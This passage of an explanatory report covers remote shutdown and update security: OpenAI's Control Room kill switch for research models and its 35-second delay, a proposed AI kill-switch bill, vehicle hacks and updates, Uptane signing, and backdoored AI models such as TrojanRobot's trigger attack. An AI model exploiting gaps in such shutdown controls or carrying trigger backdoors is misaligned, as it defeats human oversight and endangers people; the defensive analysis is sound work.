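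A central control can also stop a service by accident. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI changed how it monitored its servers, and all its services failed or became very slow. Full recovery took more than four hours. An attacker who took control of a kill switch could cause the same disruption deliberately.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a system for the last step, from the operator to the servers, and uses it in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system centrally tracks the jobs in which its research models produce output and can stop them within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that OpenAI had reason to review its procedures after an alert failed to trigger the expected stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists the system among the company's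 protections for models in development.

Each job has an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model first checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, and the software refuses the job's next request. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the stop is delayed because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

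A job that sends a command to an outside computer every two seconds could send about 17 more commands in 35 seconds. That could matter during a cyberattack, but the human steps under the bill would take much longer. A company could wait 15 days before reporting an incident, and the Secretary would still have to consult two other officials before giving an order.

If Control Room fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. This is called failing closed. An attacker therefore can't keep a job running by disabling Control Room, but can stop every job that depends on it. This is sensible for research, where a false stop mainly wastes computing time, but it would be much riskier for a model that hospitals use.

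Control Room covers research, while the AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers services that companies sell. A system like Control Room could have stopped the job that attacked Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have covered that job. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's public services run on a more centralized system with separate procedures for taking models offline.

### Making an order hard to forge and easy to correct

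The department could sign each order with a secret key so the company can verify who sent it. The order should contain a serial number, an expiry time and the exact name of the model, so that nobody can reuse an old order or apply it to another product. The company could also confirm the order by calling a number both sides agreed on in advance. Without such checks, an outsider could forge an order, just as outsiders can forge Poland's radio-stop signal.

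Requiring two people to approve an order protects against a stolen key or a rogue official, but it can cause delays. Suppose each official can be reached in time in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others. If two particular officials must both sign, the order goes out in time in about 90% of emergencies. If any two of three can sign, the figure rises to more than 99%, which is better than with one official alone. A thief would still need two keys. The bill requires the Secretary only to consult two other officials, who could not veto the order. The company could also require two employees to approve the command to the servers.

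Partial stops reduce the damage from a mistake. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic suspended two models for everyone in June because it could not separate the users named in the order from the rest. If a company can separate users by country, account or type of task, an official has less reason to order a full shutdown.

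A company could test the chain from order to shutdown by running drills on a small share of its servers and measuring how long each step takes. Some drills should include a forged order to test whether employees reject it. Officials and companies should also keep separate logs of every order and command that neither can alter later. A company could then prove that it received an order, and an auditor could see whether an administrator had stopped more than the order required.

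The bill's appeal process is slow compared with the order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the appeal fails. A company that takes the full 48 hours could therefore spend a week offline before getting a reply from the official who gave the order. It can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Requiring an independent judge to review every order within two days would be a stronger safeguard, and having orders expire unless the judge extended them would be stronger still.

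Users also need a fallback. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on a covered model. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming scans could switch to an earlier version, but that version may have the same fault or be covered by the same order. A model from another company would be safer, as long as the hospital has tested it beforehand. Staff also need to know how to sort the scans without any model. A robot that gets its plans from a data center has less time to respond to a shutdown, so it should be able to reach a safe state using only its own computer.

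### What supporters and critics disagree about

Supporters argue that current law does not guarantee that a company can stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups backing the bill, calls this a gap. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that allow a car to go fast, and expects companies with good controls to win more customers. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. The poll shows that people like the idea of an off switch, but it is probably weak evidence of whether they would trust a particular official with it.

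The best argument for the bill may be the order against Anthropic, which showed that the government can already take a model offline. Congress is therefore partly choosing between an improvised power and one with conditions, reports and an appeal. But the bill does not limit the export powers, so the government would keep the improvised power alongside the new one.

Some opponents fear abuse, and *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". This exaggerates the risk, because the Secretary has to find that an incident occurred and choose a proportionate response. However, the definition of loss of control is very broad and does not require harm. If an AI office assistant ignored its instructions and rearranged a customer's files, an official could argue that it had pursued an unintended goal. Requiring a minimum level of danger would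 make the power much harder to abuse.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an October 2026 article on the legal website Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier make the objection more generally, writing that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use the switch, but too broad about when they could use it.

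The bill is least clear about what the switch would shut off. It lists "shut down" separately from stopping inference but doesn't explain the difference. An "artificial intelligence system" could mean one version of a model, all its versions or every product that contains it. Several companies may sell access to the same model, and the government would need to issue a separate order to each one that met the revenue threshold. A company below the threshold could keep offering the model unless CISA changed the definition.

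### Copies that an order does not reach

A shutdown order works only on servers whose operators obey it. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and nobody has a central list of the copies. A thief who has stolen weights will ignore the order, and a company abroad may be outside the jurisdiction of American courts. TechRound warns that a capability "may already be out in the wild" by the time a government acts.

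The bill deals only indirectly with models whose weights have been published. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how a company makes its weights available, so it could set special rules for these models. But no rule can recall files that people have already downloaded. Off switches inside AI chips might disable some of these copies, but they would also give attackers new targets.

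A shutdown order is most useful when the danger depends on one company's servers, such as when customers misuse a model that only its developer runs. It is also more useful if the weights are well protected, because a single stolen copy can keep the model available after the official service stops. The order also makes protection more important, because the company must preserve the weights while the model is offline, and a thief could still copy them.

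## Remote control through updates: the 2015 Jeep hack and the Yutong bus test

Many makers of cars and buses can still change the software in vehicles they sold years ago, which a developer cannot do with copies of an AI model after publishing its weights. In 2015 two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to interfere with its driving from miles away. In 2025 Oslo's public transport operator concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could in theory stop one of its buses through the ordinary update service.

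### Where a vehicle's networks meet

A modern car contains dozens of small computers. Some run the screen, music and navigation. Others, including a mobile modem with a SIM card, handle communications. The rest control the motor, brakes, steering and transmission, and in an electric bus, the battery. These usually exchange messages over CAN buses, as the joints of the Berkeley humanoid do.

Makers could keep these groups entirely separate, but customers would lose functions they like. A radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs speed data, an app that warms the cabin needs a connection to the heater, and a modem that calls for help after a crash needs a signal that the airbags have gone off. Remote diagnosis and updates need the deepest connection, because the maker has to read fault reports from the driving computers and sometimes replace their software.

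A CAN message contains a number identifying its type but no proof of who sent it. A brake computer therefore cannot distinguish a genuine message from a forged one sent by a hijacked radio on the same network. Carmakers rely on a gateway, a computer or chip that sits between groups of the car's computers and decides which messages may cross. For example, it can let the radio read the speed but reject anything the radio sends to the brakes.

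### The Jeep on the highway

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that researchers had been inserting messages into cars' CAN buses since 2010, but critics dismissed those attacks because they required close physical access to the car. Charlie Miller, of Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, responded by attacking an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. Black Hat's 2015 summary of their conference talk, which has the same title, criticizes a debate in which "either we're all going to die or our cars are perfectly safe".

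The Jeep's entertainment system had its own mobile connection, and a flaw let strangers run programs on the system. They could not yet control the driving functions, because the entertainment computer could not send CAN messages itself. A second chip sat between it and the driving computers, and that chip's normal firmware did not relay such commands.

That chip accepted new firmware without a valid signature. Miller and Valasek replaced its firmware with a version that passed their messages to the driving computers, which acted on them. A signature check on this one chip would probably have confined the attack to the entertainment system.

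In July 2015 Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove the Jeep on a highway while the two researchers sat about ten miles away. According to ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015), the researchers first tampered with the air conditioning, entertainment system and windscreen wipers, then cut the transmission, and the car slowed to a halt. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Fortune (2015) also lists steering among the functions they could control, although at the time they could turn the wheel only when the car was in reverse.

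eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) reports that Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. (The speakers' biography for Miller and Valasek in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* gives 1.5 million.) Although attackers could reach these cars over the mobile network, the repair could not be delivered that way. Fiat Chrysler mailed USB sticks to owners, who had to install the new software themselves or ask a dealer to do it. Sprint, the mobile carrier, also blocked the connections that the attack used, which protected even cars whose owners did not install the update.

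### Two buses in a mine

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and the neighboring county of Akershus. In August 2026, 305 of its 1,401 buses came from Chinese factories and Oslo had ordered 76 more, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. In the summer of 2025, Ruter had two electric buses tested in a disused mine west of Oslo. One was new and made by the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL. The rock blocked external signals, so the testers could study the buses' connections in isolation (Fortune, 2025).

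Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes two scenarios, surveillance and outside interference. The result was reassuring for video surveillance because the buses' cameras are not connected to the internet and cannot send pictures to anyone.

Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnosis through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus, by contrast, cannot receive updates over the air, and ScandAsia reports that any change to its software requires a physical connection.

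Ruter reported no shutdown and mentioned no hidden stop command. The danger it described comes from access that Yutong needs for maintenance. The comparison is also weak evidence about Chinese and European makers in general, because the Yutong bus was new and the European one was three years old. A newer European bus may well receive updates by radio too.

The experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them. Such flaws matter because an outsider who takes over an update platform may gain the maker's access to the vehicles it serves.

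Ruter was fairly optimistic about defending its buses. The Yutong's systems are only loosely integrated, and only one route connects its critical functions to the outside world, so an operator can easily block it. Ruter compares today's buses to cars from 2016. It expects defending them to get harder as makers add driver assistance and automation, which need closer links between the systems.

### Yutong's reply

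Yutong said that its European vehicles do not support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking, and that it stores their data, encrypted, in Germany. Its British dealer, Pelican, said Yutong could not change a bus or reduce its speed without the owner's involvement, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* mentions that Yutong also told The Straits Times that remote intervention was technically impossible.

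The first statement is compatible with Ruter's findings. Ruter was worried about the battery and power supply, and a bus without power stops even if nobody can steer it remotely. A list of remote functions also describes only the current software, and an update can add more. The claim that intervention is impossible is therefore much harder to accept for a bus that receives updates by radio.

The claim is more plausible for Britain, where Pelican installs updates only in person and with the operator's written permission. But Pelican introduced that procedure in 2025, and changing a procedure is easier than adding a radio to a bus that lacks one. To test the claim, an engineer would have to check whether a British bus rejects a remote update, not just whether anybody normally sends one.

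### The maker's power is not a flaw

Outsiders exploited a software flaw in the Jeep that Fiat Chrysler wanted to fix as much as the owners did, and the attack stopped working once the company fixed it. The Yutong bus had a legitimate update channel that worked as intended, so there is no flaw to patch, and any patch would probably arrive through the same channel. An operator who is worried about the maker can only limit what the channel does, monitor it, or buy a different bus.

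Yutong has a strong commercial reason not to misuse its access. EconoTimes reports that it sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025 and earned more from them than from its sales in China. If Yutong stopped the buses in even one city, foreign buyers would probably cancel their contracts. Norway's transport ministry also considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly attack Chinese vehicle brands (Samferdselsdepartementet, consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, 2026).

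The argument from sales is weakest in a serious crisis, when a government may care more about a rival's transport than about bus exports. The ministry points out that Norway would then need its buses more, for instance to evacuate civilians or move soldiers. Misuse would therefore be both more likely and more damaging. The argument also doesn't apply to criminals who break into the maker's servers.

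### What three countries have done since

Norway's national road authority estimates that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation by 2033. The transport ministry proposes guidance, rather than a ban, asking the counties, which buy most bus services, to get a significant share of their buses from partner countries and to use several makers. Different models tend to have different weaknesses, so one attack or one withheld spare part would stop fewer buses. The transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, warned against dependence on one supplier or one country (Tu.no, *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, 2026). The consultation on the proposal ran until 19 November 2026.

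The ministry would also let counties depart from the zero-emission rule for new city buses if security requires it. The ministry stresses that the weaknesses are in modern buses generally, and a connected diesel bus has the same ones. So the exemption makes sense only because China makes so many of the electric buses on the market, which leaves buyers with fewer alternatives.

Norwegian authorities know less about technical remedies. In May 2026 the Ministry of Transport ordered the national road authority to find out what data buses send and receive, and whether they can run for long periods without a network connection. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 February 2027 for the results.

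The Danish transport authority Movia has 469 Chinese-made electric buses, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. By November 2025, Movia was reviewing its own and its operators' risk assessments, including the danger of remote deactivation, according to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). In September 2026, Movia published an assessment by the consultancy EY, which gave it no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others.

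EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses. Yutong's score of 100% for software updates therefore shows that its paperwork was in order, which is weaker evidence than Ruter's test. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia still plans to tighten security and wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports. In 2025 Movia estimated that choosing European electric buses in future tenders would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

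In January 2026 Baroness Pidgeon told the House of Lords that about 700 Yutong buses were running in the United Kingdom and asked for firewalls to be a purchasing requirement (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government answered in May that England had just over 600, about 2% of its buses, and that it considered the risk managed because workshops install the updates. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) adds that Britain has brought UN regulations on vehicle cybersecurity (R155) and software updates (R156) into its own law. Yutong says its European buses already comply with both, so these rules alone will change little about the bus that worried Ruter.

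### Two bad updates without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file made the software try to read a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

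CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most computers that had already crashed kept crashing at each restart, often before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main program, but not this type of data file, which went to everyone at once.

In October 2025 some owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an update for the entertainment system's communications software. Their cars then lost power, some of them on the highway. Stellantis, which now owns Jeep, stopped the release and issued a corrected version within about a day. As in Miller and Valasek's hack ten years earlier, a change to the entertainment system stopped the car, though this time by accident.

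Both updates came from the real maker through its normal channel, so signature checks would have accepted them.

### Updating 10,000 machines in stages

In a staged release, the maker updates a small part of the fleet, waits, and continues only if nothing has gone wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its data files after the failure.

Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots. It can update all of them on Monday, or update 1% on Monday, bring the total to 10% on Tuesday and finish on Wednesday. The table assumes the company halts the release as soon as the update causes one robot to fail.

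| Fault in the update | Robots stopped, all at once | Robots stopped, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every robot within minutes | 10,000 | 100 |
| Stops one robot in 200 within a day | 50 | 3 or 4 on average |
| Stops every robot after 30 days | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The first kind of fault resembles CrowdStrike's, and releasing the update in stages works very well against it. The second is harder to catch. The chance that at least one of the first 100 robots fails is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%, so the company will probably go on to the next stage. Among 1,000 robots the chance is more than 99%.

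In practice, robots also break down for other reasons. If one in 100 breaks down on a normal day, the company expects ten breakdowns among 1,000 robots. The faulty update raises this to 15, but an increase of that size could also happen by chance. To check whether the update is the cause, the company can compare the updated robots with a similar group that still runs the old software. It can also look at error reports, which may show a common cause after only two or three failures.

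Releasing an update in stages does not protect against a fault that appears after the last stage. An attacker who controls the updates can create such a fault by setting it to trigger on a later date. Longer waits between stages help against accidental faults, but they also delay security fixes for the last robots. If a worm like the one Laflamme demonstrated on Unitree's robots were already spreading, stages of an hour might be safer than stages of a day.

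The first 100 robots to get an update should include every model and work in different cities and weather. If all 100 belong to one hospital, a bad update will stop that hospital's whole fleet, even though only 1% of the company's robots fail.

### What the operator can control

An operator that can hold updates back can roll them out to its own vehicles in stages, even if the maker releases them to every vehicle at once. Ruter is installing firewalls that delay the signals to its Yutong buses, so that it can examine updates before they arrive. It could then try each update on three buses for a week before the other 300 get it.

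Such a firewall is a gateway on the vehicle's connection to the outside world. It can let battery temperatures out and block unexpected commands, but it cannot easily be used to check an update. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that makers encrypt their updates and protect them as intellectual property, so the operator cannot see what an update will change. Tjomsland belongs to the Lion Cage project, which researched the buses. A trial on a few buses will show whether the update breaks something, but not whether it contains a hidden function.

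The gateway also has to cover every route into the vehicle. Pelican says that an operator can isolate a Yutong bus by unplugging its SIM card, without affecting how it drives. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that nobody demonstrated this in Ruter's test, and that signals can also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through a SIM built invisibly into a chip. Ruter found only one route to the critical functions of the bus it tested, which supports Pelican's claim for that model, but the check is worth repeating on each new model.

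A second gateway should sit inside the vehicle, between the communications systems and the driving controls. Fiat Chrysler began fitting one to its cars with the 2018 model year, and a workshop's diagnostic tool must be authenticated before it can change anything. This closes a route that strangers could use, but independent workshops now need the maker's approval for some repairs. After the Newag affair, a buyer might reasonably want that approval guaranteed in the contract.

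Installing updates only while a vehicle is parked prevents a restart in traffic. The equivalent for a walking robot is to update only while it sits on its charging station. This rule is not enough by itself, because the Jeep hybrids failed on later drives. An operator should also test the machine away from people before it returns to work, for example by driving a bus around the depot for a few laps.

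Requiring the operator's consent for updates gives the operator time for such tests. Canberra's Yutong buses have never had remote updates enabled, and the city's transport agency installs the software itself, according to the ACT Government's *Sovereign control of Yutong buses* (2025). But an operator who postpones every update also postpones the security fixes, and an owner has little real choice if the vehicle stops working properly when they refuse an update.

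How well these rules protect the operator depends on whose equipment enforces them. If the maker's software asks for permission and checks that the bus is parked, the rules protect against accidents and many outsiders, but the maker can remove them with another update. A firewall that the operator owns, or a disabled radio, also protects against the maker.

Vehicles should be able to run without the maker's server. A bus that needs an answer from abroad before it starts, or a robot that must log in before it can walk, will stand still if a cable breaks, the maker goes bankrupt or a government cuts the connection. An operator can test this by disconnecting one machine for a month, which should also reveal certificates that expire and services that stop working without warning.

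The last defense is a spare copy of the old software. The machine installs the new version in a separate part of its memory and restarts. If the new version crashes or fails its self-test, the machine automatically returns to the old one. A similar system could have restored many of the computers disabled by CrowdStrike's update without a technician. R156 requires makers to ensure that a vehicle can return to the previous version, or at least enter a safe state, after an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement may not cover an update like the one for the Jeep hybrids, which installed normally and failed later.

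A spare copy of the old version conflicts with rollback protection, because an attacker could bring back a fixed flaw by making the new version fail. One compromise is to keep the old version for a trial period, perhaps a week, and let the machine run it only with its network connections switched off. Once the operator confirms that the new version works, the machine permanently refuses the old one.

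## Uptane: an update system designed to survive stolen keys

An operator that delays and tests updates still relies on each machine to check who issued them. Many machines check a single signature, so anyone who steals the maker's signing key can send them any software. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the signing among several keys kept in different places.

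### Why one signing key is not enough

A maker with one signing key has to choose between convenience and security. If the key is on a server that signs new software automatically, an intruder may be able to reach it. Keeping it on a token in a safe means an employee has to open the safe for every release, which is impractical for a company that prepares a different set of software for each vehicle.

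In 2018 attackers broke into the update system of the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS and sent out a back door signed with the company's certificates. The security company Kaspersky, which discovered the attack, estimated that it had reached more than a million computers. The attackers targeted only about 600 of them, and the back door did nothing noticeable on the others.

Recovering from such a theft is also difficult. The maker has to tell every machine to stop accepting the stolen key, but if the machines trust only that key, the thief can sign equally valid messages.

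An attacker may not need a key. In 2008 Justin Cappos and colleagues at the University of Arizona invented a company, rented a server and offered to distribute software for five versions of Linux. All five projects accepted the server as an official source. The researchers could not forge signatures, but an attacker in their position could have kept supplying old, validly signed software with known flaws.

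### The four roles

In 2010 Cappos and three other researchers presented The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for software updates. According to the website API Evangelist, TUF is built on the assumption that attackers will eventually compromise the server that distributes the software. It therefore divides the signing of metadata, small files of information about the software, among four roles, each with its own keys.

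- The root role signs a list of the public keys that belong to all four roles, and can cancel a stolen key.
- The targets role signs a description of each software file, with its name, size and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of every targets file, which shows what the maker has released together.
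- The timestamp role signs a short note that identifies the newest snapshot.

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date.

The roles need different levels of protection. The root role might sign once a year, so its keys can stay in safes. The timestamp role may have to sign every day, so its key is usually on a server. A thief who steals only the timestamp key can hide new updates for a while but can't make a machine accept false software.

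TUF also makes it easier to recover from key theft. A new list of root keys needs signatures from enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A robot that has been in storage for two years downloads every list it missed, in order, and checks each one against the list before it.

### Two repositories that must agree

TUF works well when everyone installs the same file, but cars of the same model can contain different computers from different suppliers. Cappos, by then at New York University, worked with researchers at two other American institutions to adapt TUF for vehicles, and they called the result Uptane. It became a formal standard in July 2019, and the current version, 2.1.0, dates from June 2023.

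The Uptane standard requires two repositories, which are servers that each have their own set of the four roles. The image repository holds all the software the maker has released. People control it and don't change it often, so they can keep its most important keys offline. The maker can also let suppliers sign the firmware for their own parts, which Uptane calls delegation.

The director repository automatically selects what each vehicle should install, using a private database of vehicles and the computers inside them. It has to sign new instructions whenever a vehicle requests them, so its keys must be online. The maker can also use it to release an update in stages.

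A vehicle that checks both repositories installs a file only if they agree. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose only among files that the image repository has signed. Someone who steals the image repository's keys can sign a false file, but vehicles will not install it unless the director instructs them to. Uptane's designers do not claim that it can withstand an attacker who controls both repositories.

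### One update to a motor controller

Uptane's designers wrote the standard for road vehicles but say it could also work for drones and medical devices. Suppose a company uses it for wheeled delivery robots. The supplier of the motor controllers has found that version 6 of the firmware brakes slightly too late, and has written version 7.

1. The supplier signs a description of version 7, including its size, its hash, a release number and the model of controller it fits. The maker adds the file and the description to the image repository, and the snapshot and timestamp roles sign new lists.
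2. One computer in the robot, called the primary, handles updates for the others. It collects a signed report from each of them about the software it is running, and sends these to the director. Each report contains a number that changes every time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The director sees that the motor controller still has version 6 and checks that version 7 is compatible with the robot's other software. It then signs an instruction containing the serial number of that one controller.
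4. The primary gets the time from a secure source. It checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata, and then the same four kinds from the image repository.
5. The primary compares the two descriptions of version 7. If they match, it downloads the file and checks that its size and hash match as well.
6. The motor controller receives the file and repeats some or all of these checks. It also checks that the instruction contains its own serial number and that the release number is not lower than before.
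7. Once the robot is parked, the controller saves a copy of version 6, installs version 7 and reports the result.

### Which check stops which attack

| Attack | What the robot receives | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| False file | Altered motor firmware | Signatures of the two repositories, or the hash |
| Old version | Genuine firmware with a known flaw | Version number of the metadata, or the release number |
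| Frozen server | The same genuine but outdated metadata every day | Expiry date |
| Mismatched set | New motor firmware with an old program that cannot work with it | Version numbers in the snapshot |
| Endless file | Data that would fill the controller's memory | Size in the signed description |

The release number matters most if an intruder controls the director. The intruder can then sign fresh metadata that points to an old file, so checking the metadata's version number no longer detects the rollback. Uptane recommends a release number but does not require one, and a maker who leaves it out loses this protection. Makers who use release numbers can still undo a bad update. If version 7 is faulty, they can release the code of version 6 again as version 8.

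If the timestamp metadata expires after one day, an attacker can hide a new update for at most a day before the robot detects this. The robot still doesn't get the update, but it can raise an alarm. The expiry date works only if the robot's clock is right. An attacker who could set the clock back by a month could make last month's metadata look valid. *Uptane Implementation Specification*, a presentation by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, describes a time server that prevents this. The vehicle sends the server a list of tokens, one for each computer, and the server returns the tokens and the current time in a signed message. An attacker can't reuse an earlier answer because it would contain the wrong tokens. The current standard lets makers use any secure source of time.

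Uptane's protection against mismatched software is weaker. The snapshot helps if a thief has stolen a supplier's key, but an intruder who controls the director could probably still make the robot install two genuine but incompatible files, because each would pass its checks individually. The robot therefore also needs a way to reach a safe state when its parts stop working together.

### Full and partial checking

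In full verification, a computer compares the metadata of both repositories. In partial verification, it checks only the time and the director's targets metadata. The primary must perform full verification, and the other computers should if they can. Any computer that receives updates over the air must perform at least partial verification, and one that can't has to be updated in another way.

Partial verification exists because some vehicle computers have very little memory and a slow connection. Motor controllers often use small chips too, so the part that can hurt people may get the weakest checks. The primary normally stops a false file before it reaches the controller. But an attacker who has stolen the director's targets key and broken into the primary can install anything on a controller that performs only partial verification.

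An attacker could realistically break into a robot's primary, since researchers gained full control of the Unitree G1's main computer over Bluetooth. A motor controller with enough memory for full verification is probably worth the extra cost.

### How many keys a thief needs

Each role can also require several signatures. In an m-of-n rule, n people hold a key each and any m of them must sign. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen during a robot's life, and that the thefts are independent. A maker with a single key then has a 5% chance of losing control of its updates. With a two-of-three rule, the thief needs exactly two keys or all three:

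3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

People also lose keys or forget passwords, and if too few keys are left, the maker can't sign anything. The table assumes that each key also has a 5% chance of being lost.

| Rule | Thief can sign | Maker can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

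Among rules that use only a few keys, two-of-two protects best against theft but nearly doubles the risk of lockout, so two-of-three is usually the better choice. A project can also set different rules for different roles. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, which sets the release rules for an open-source programming tool, requires at least two root signatures for official releases but only one targets signature. This is sensible because the root key holders can replace a stolen targets key.

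Key thefts are often not independent. The three key holders may work in the same office, store their keys on the same brand of token or rely on the same system administrator. In 2017 researchers discovered that a software library in widely used Infineon security chips created RSA keys that an outsider could work out. A company that had generated its three keys on three of these chips would have had three weak keys.

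Suppose that each key still has a 5% chance of being stolen, but that in 1% of cases a single event exposes all the keys. The two-of-three rule then fails in about 1.5% of cases, twice as often as before. A three-of-five rule fails in about 1.1%. Adding more keys cannot bring the rate below 1%, so it helps more to keep the keys separate, so that one event cannot expose them all.

A government order can also expose all the keys at once if everyone who holds one works for the same company. To prevent this, the maker could give a key to a customer or a laboratory in another country. But the signing rule has to require the outsider's signature, because under a two-of-three rule a maker that keeps two keys can still sign without the outsider.

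### What a valid signature does not show

A signature shows where software came from, not whether it is safe. The Uptane standard excludes from its scope malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software.

The best-known attack of this kind came to light in December 2020. Attackers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program Orion manages large computer networks. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had put a program on the build server, the computer that turns source code into finished software. Whenever the server built Orion, this program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original.

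SolarWinds then signed the software containing the back door and released it as a normal update, which about 18,000 customers received. The attackers later broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a week would probably not have noticed it.

Uptane would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Even if SolarWinds had required five signatures, five honest employees would have signed the same corrupted file. Uptane also does not protect against a dishonest robot maker, who holds the keys legitimately. The director repository makes a targeted attack convenient for such a maker, because it can send a file to only one robot.

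### Independent builds and public logs

The Uptane standard recommends combining Uptane with tools that protect the production of software, such as in-toto. With in-toto, whoever carries out a production step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. These records would reveal that a file had been swapped between testing and packaging. In-toto might have missed the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers swapped a file within one step, on a server that could have signed a normal-looking record.

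Reproducible builds are a better answer to a corrupted build server. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. This takes work because many tools insert the date or a folder name into the finished program. Debian, a large Linux project, has removed such differences from most of its packages.

A robot maker could have an independent laboratory build the motor firmware a second time, and the robot could refuse any file not signed by both. An attacker would then have to corrupt two build servers in the same way. The laboratory needs the source code, which the maker may want to share only under a confidentiality agreement. If a dishonest programmer writes a back door into the source code, both builds will contain it, so somebody also has to review the code.

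Public logs guard against a maker sending one customer a special update. The maker adds the hash of every update to a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change, and the robot installs only files whose hashes are on the list. The maker can keep the update itself confidential, but if an unfamiliar hash appears, customers can ask what the file is and which robots received it. Google publishes such a log for its Pixel phones' firmware.

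A robot can check that a file is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the entire list. To confirm that a file is in a log of a million entries, the robot needs only about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

A log does not prevent an attack if nobody reads it. The log's operator could also show different lists to different robots, so several independent organizations should sign the hash that represents the list.

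### AI models as updates

A new AI model can reach a robot as an ordinary update file, and Uptane can confirm that the maker signed it. But the maker may have started from a model somebody else trained. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. The attackers used a common file format that can run a program as soon as somebody loads the model. Researchers were still finding such models a year later.

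Malware of this kind is fairly easy to avoid, because safer formats store only numbers. Old formats are still a problem, though. Keras, a popular library for building AI models, added a safe mode for loading files, but Smith and Ingram point out that it still loads files from older versions in the unsafe way. An attacker can therefore supply a file in the old format. A robot's rollback protection does not help, because the library is up to date.

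A back door in the model's weights is much harder to find. In the TrojanRobot experiments, published in 2024, researchers inserted a tampered vision model into the software of a robot arm. When a trigger object came into view, they could make the arm handle the wrong object or stop moving. Surve and colleagues found many papers on attacks against robots' AI models, but few of them describe matching defenses.

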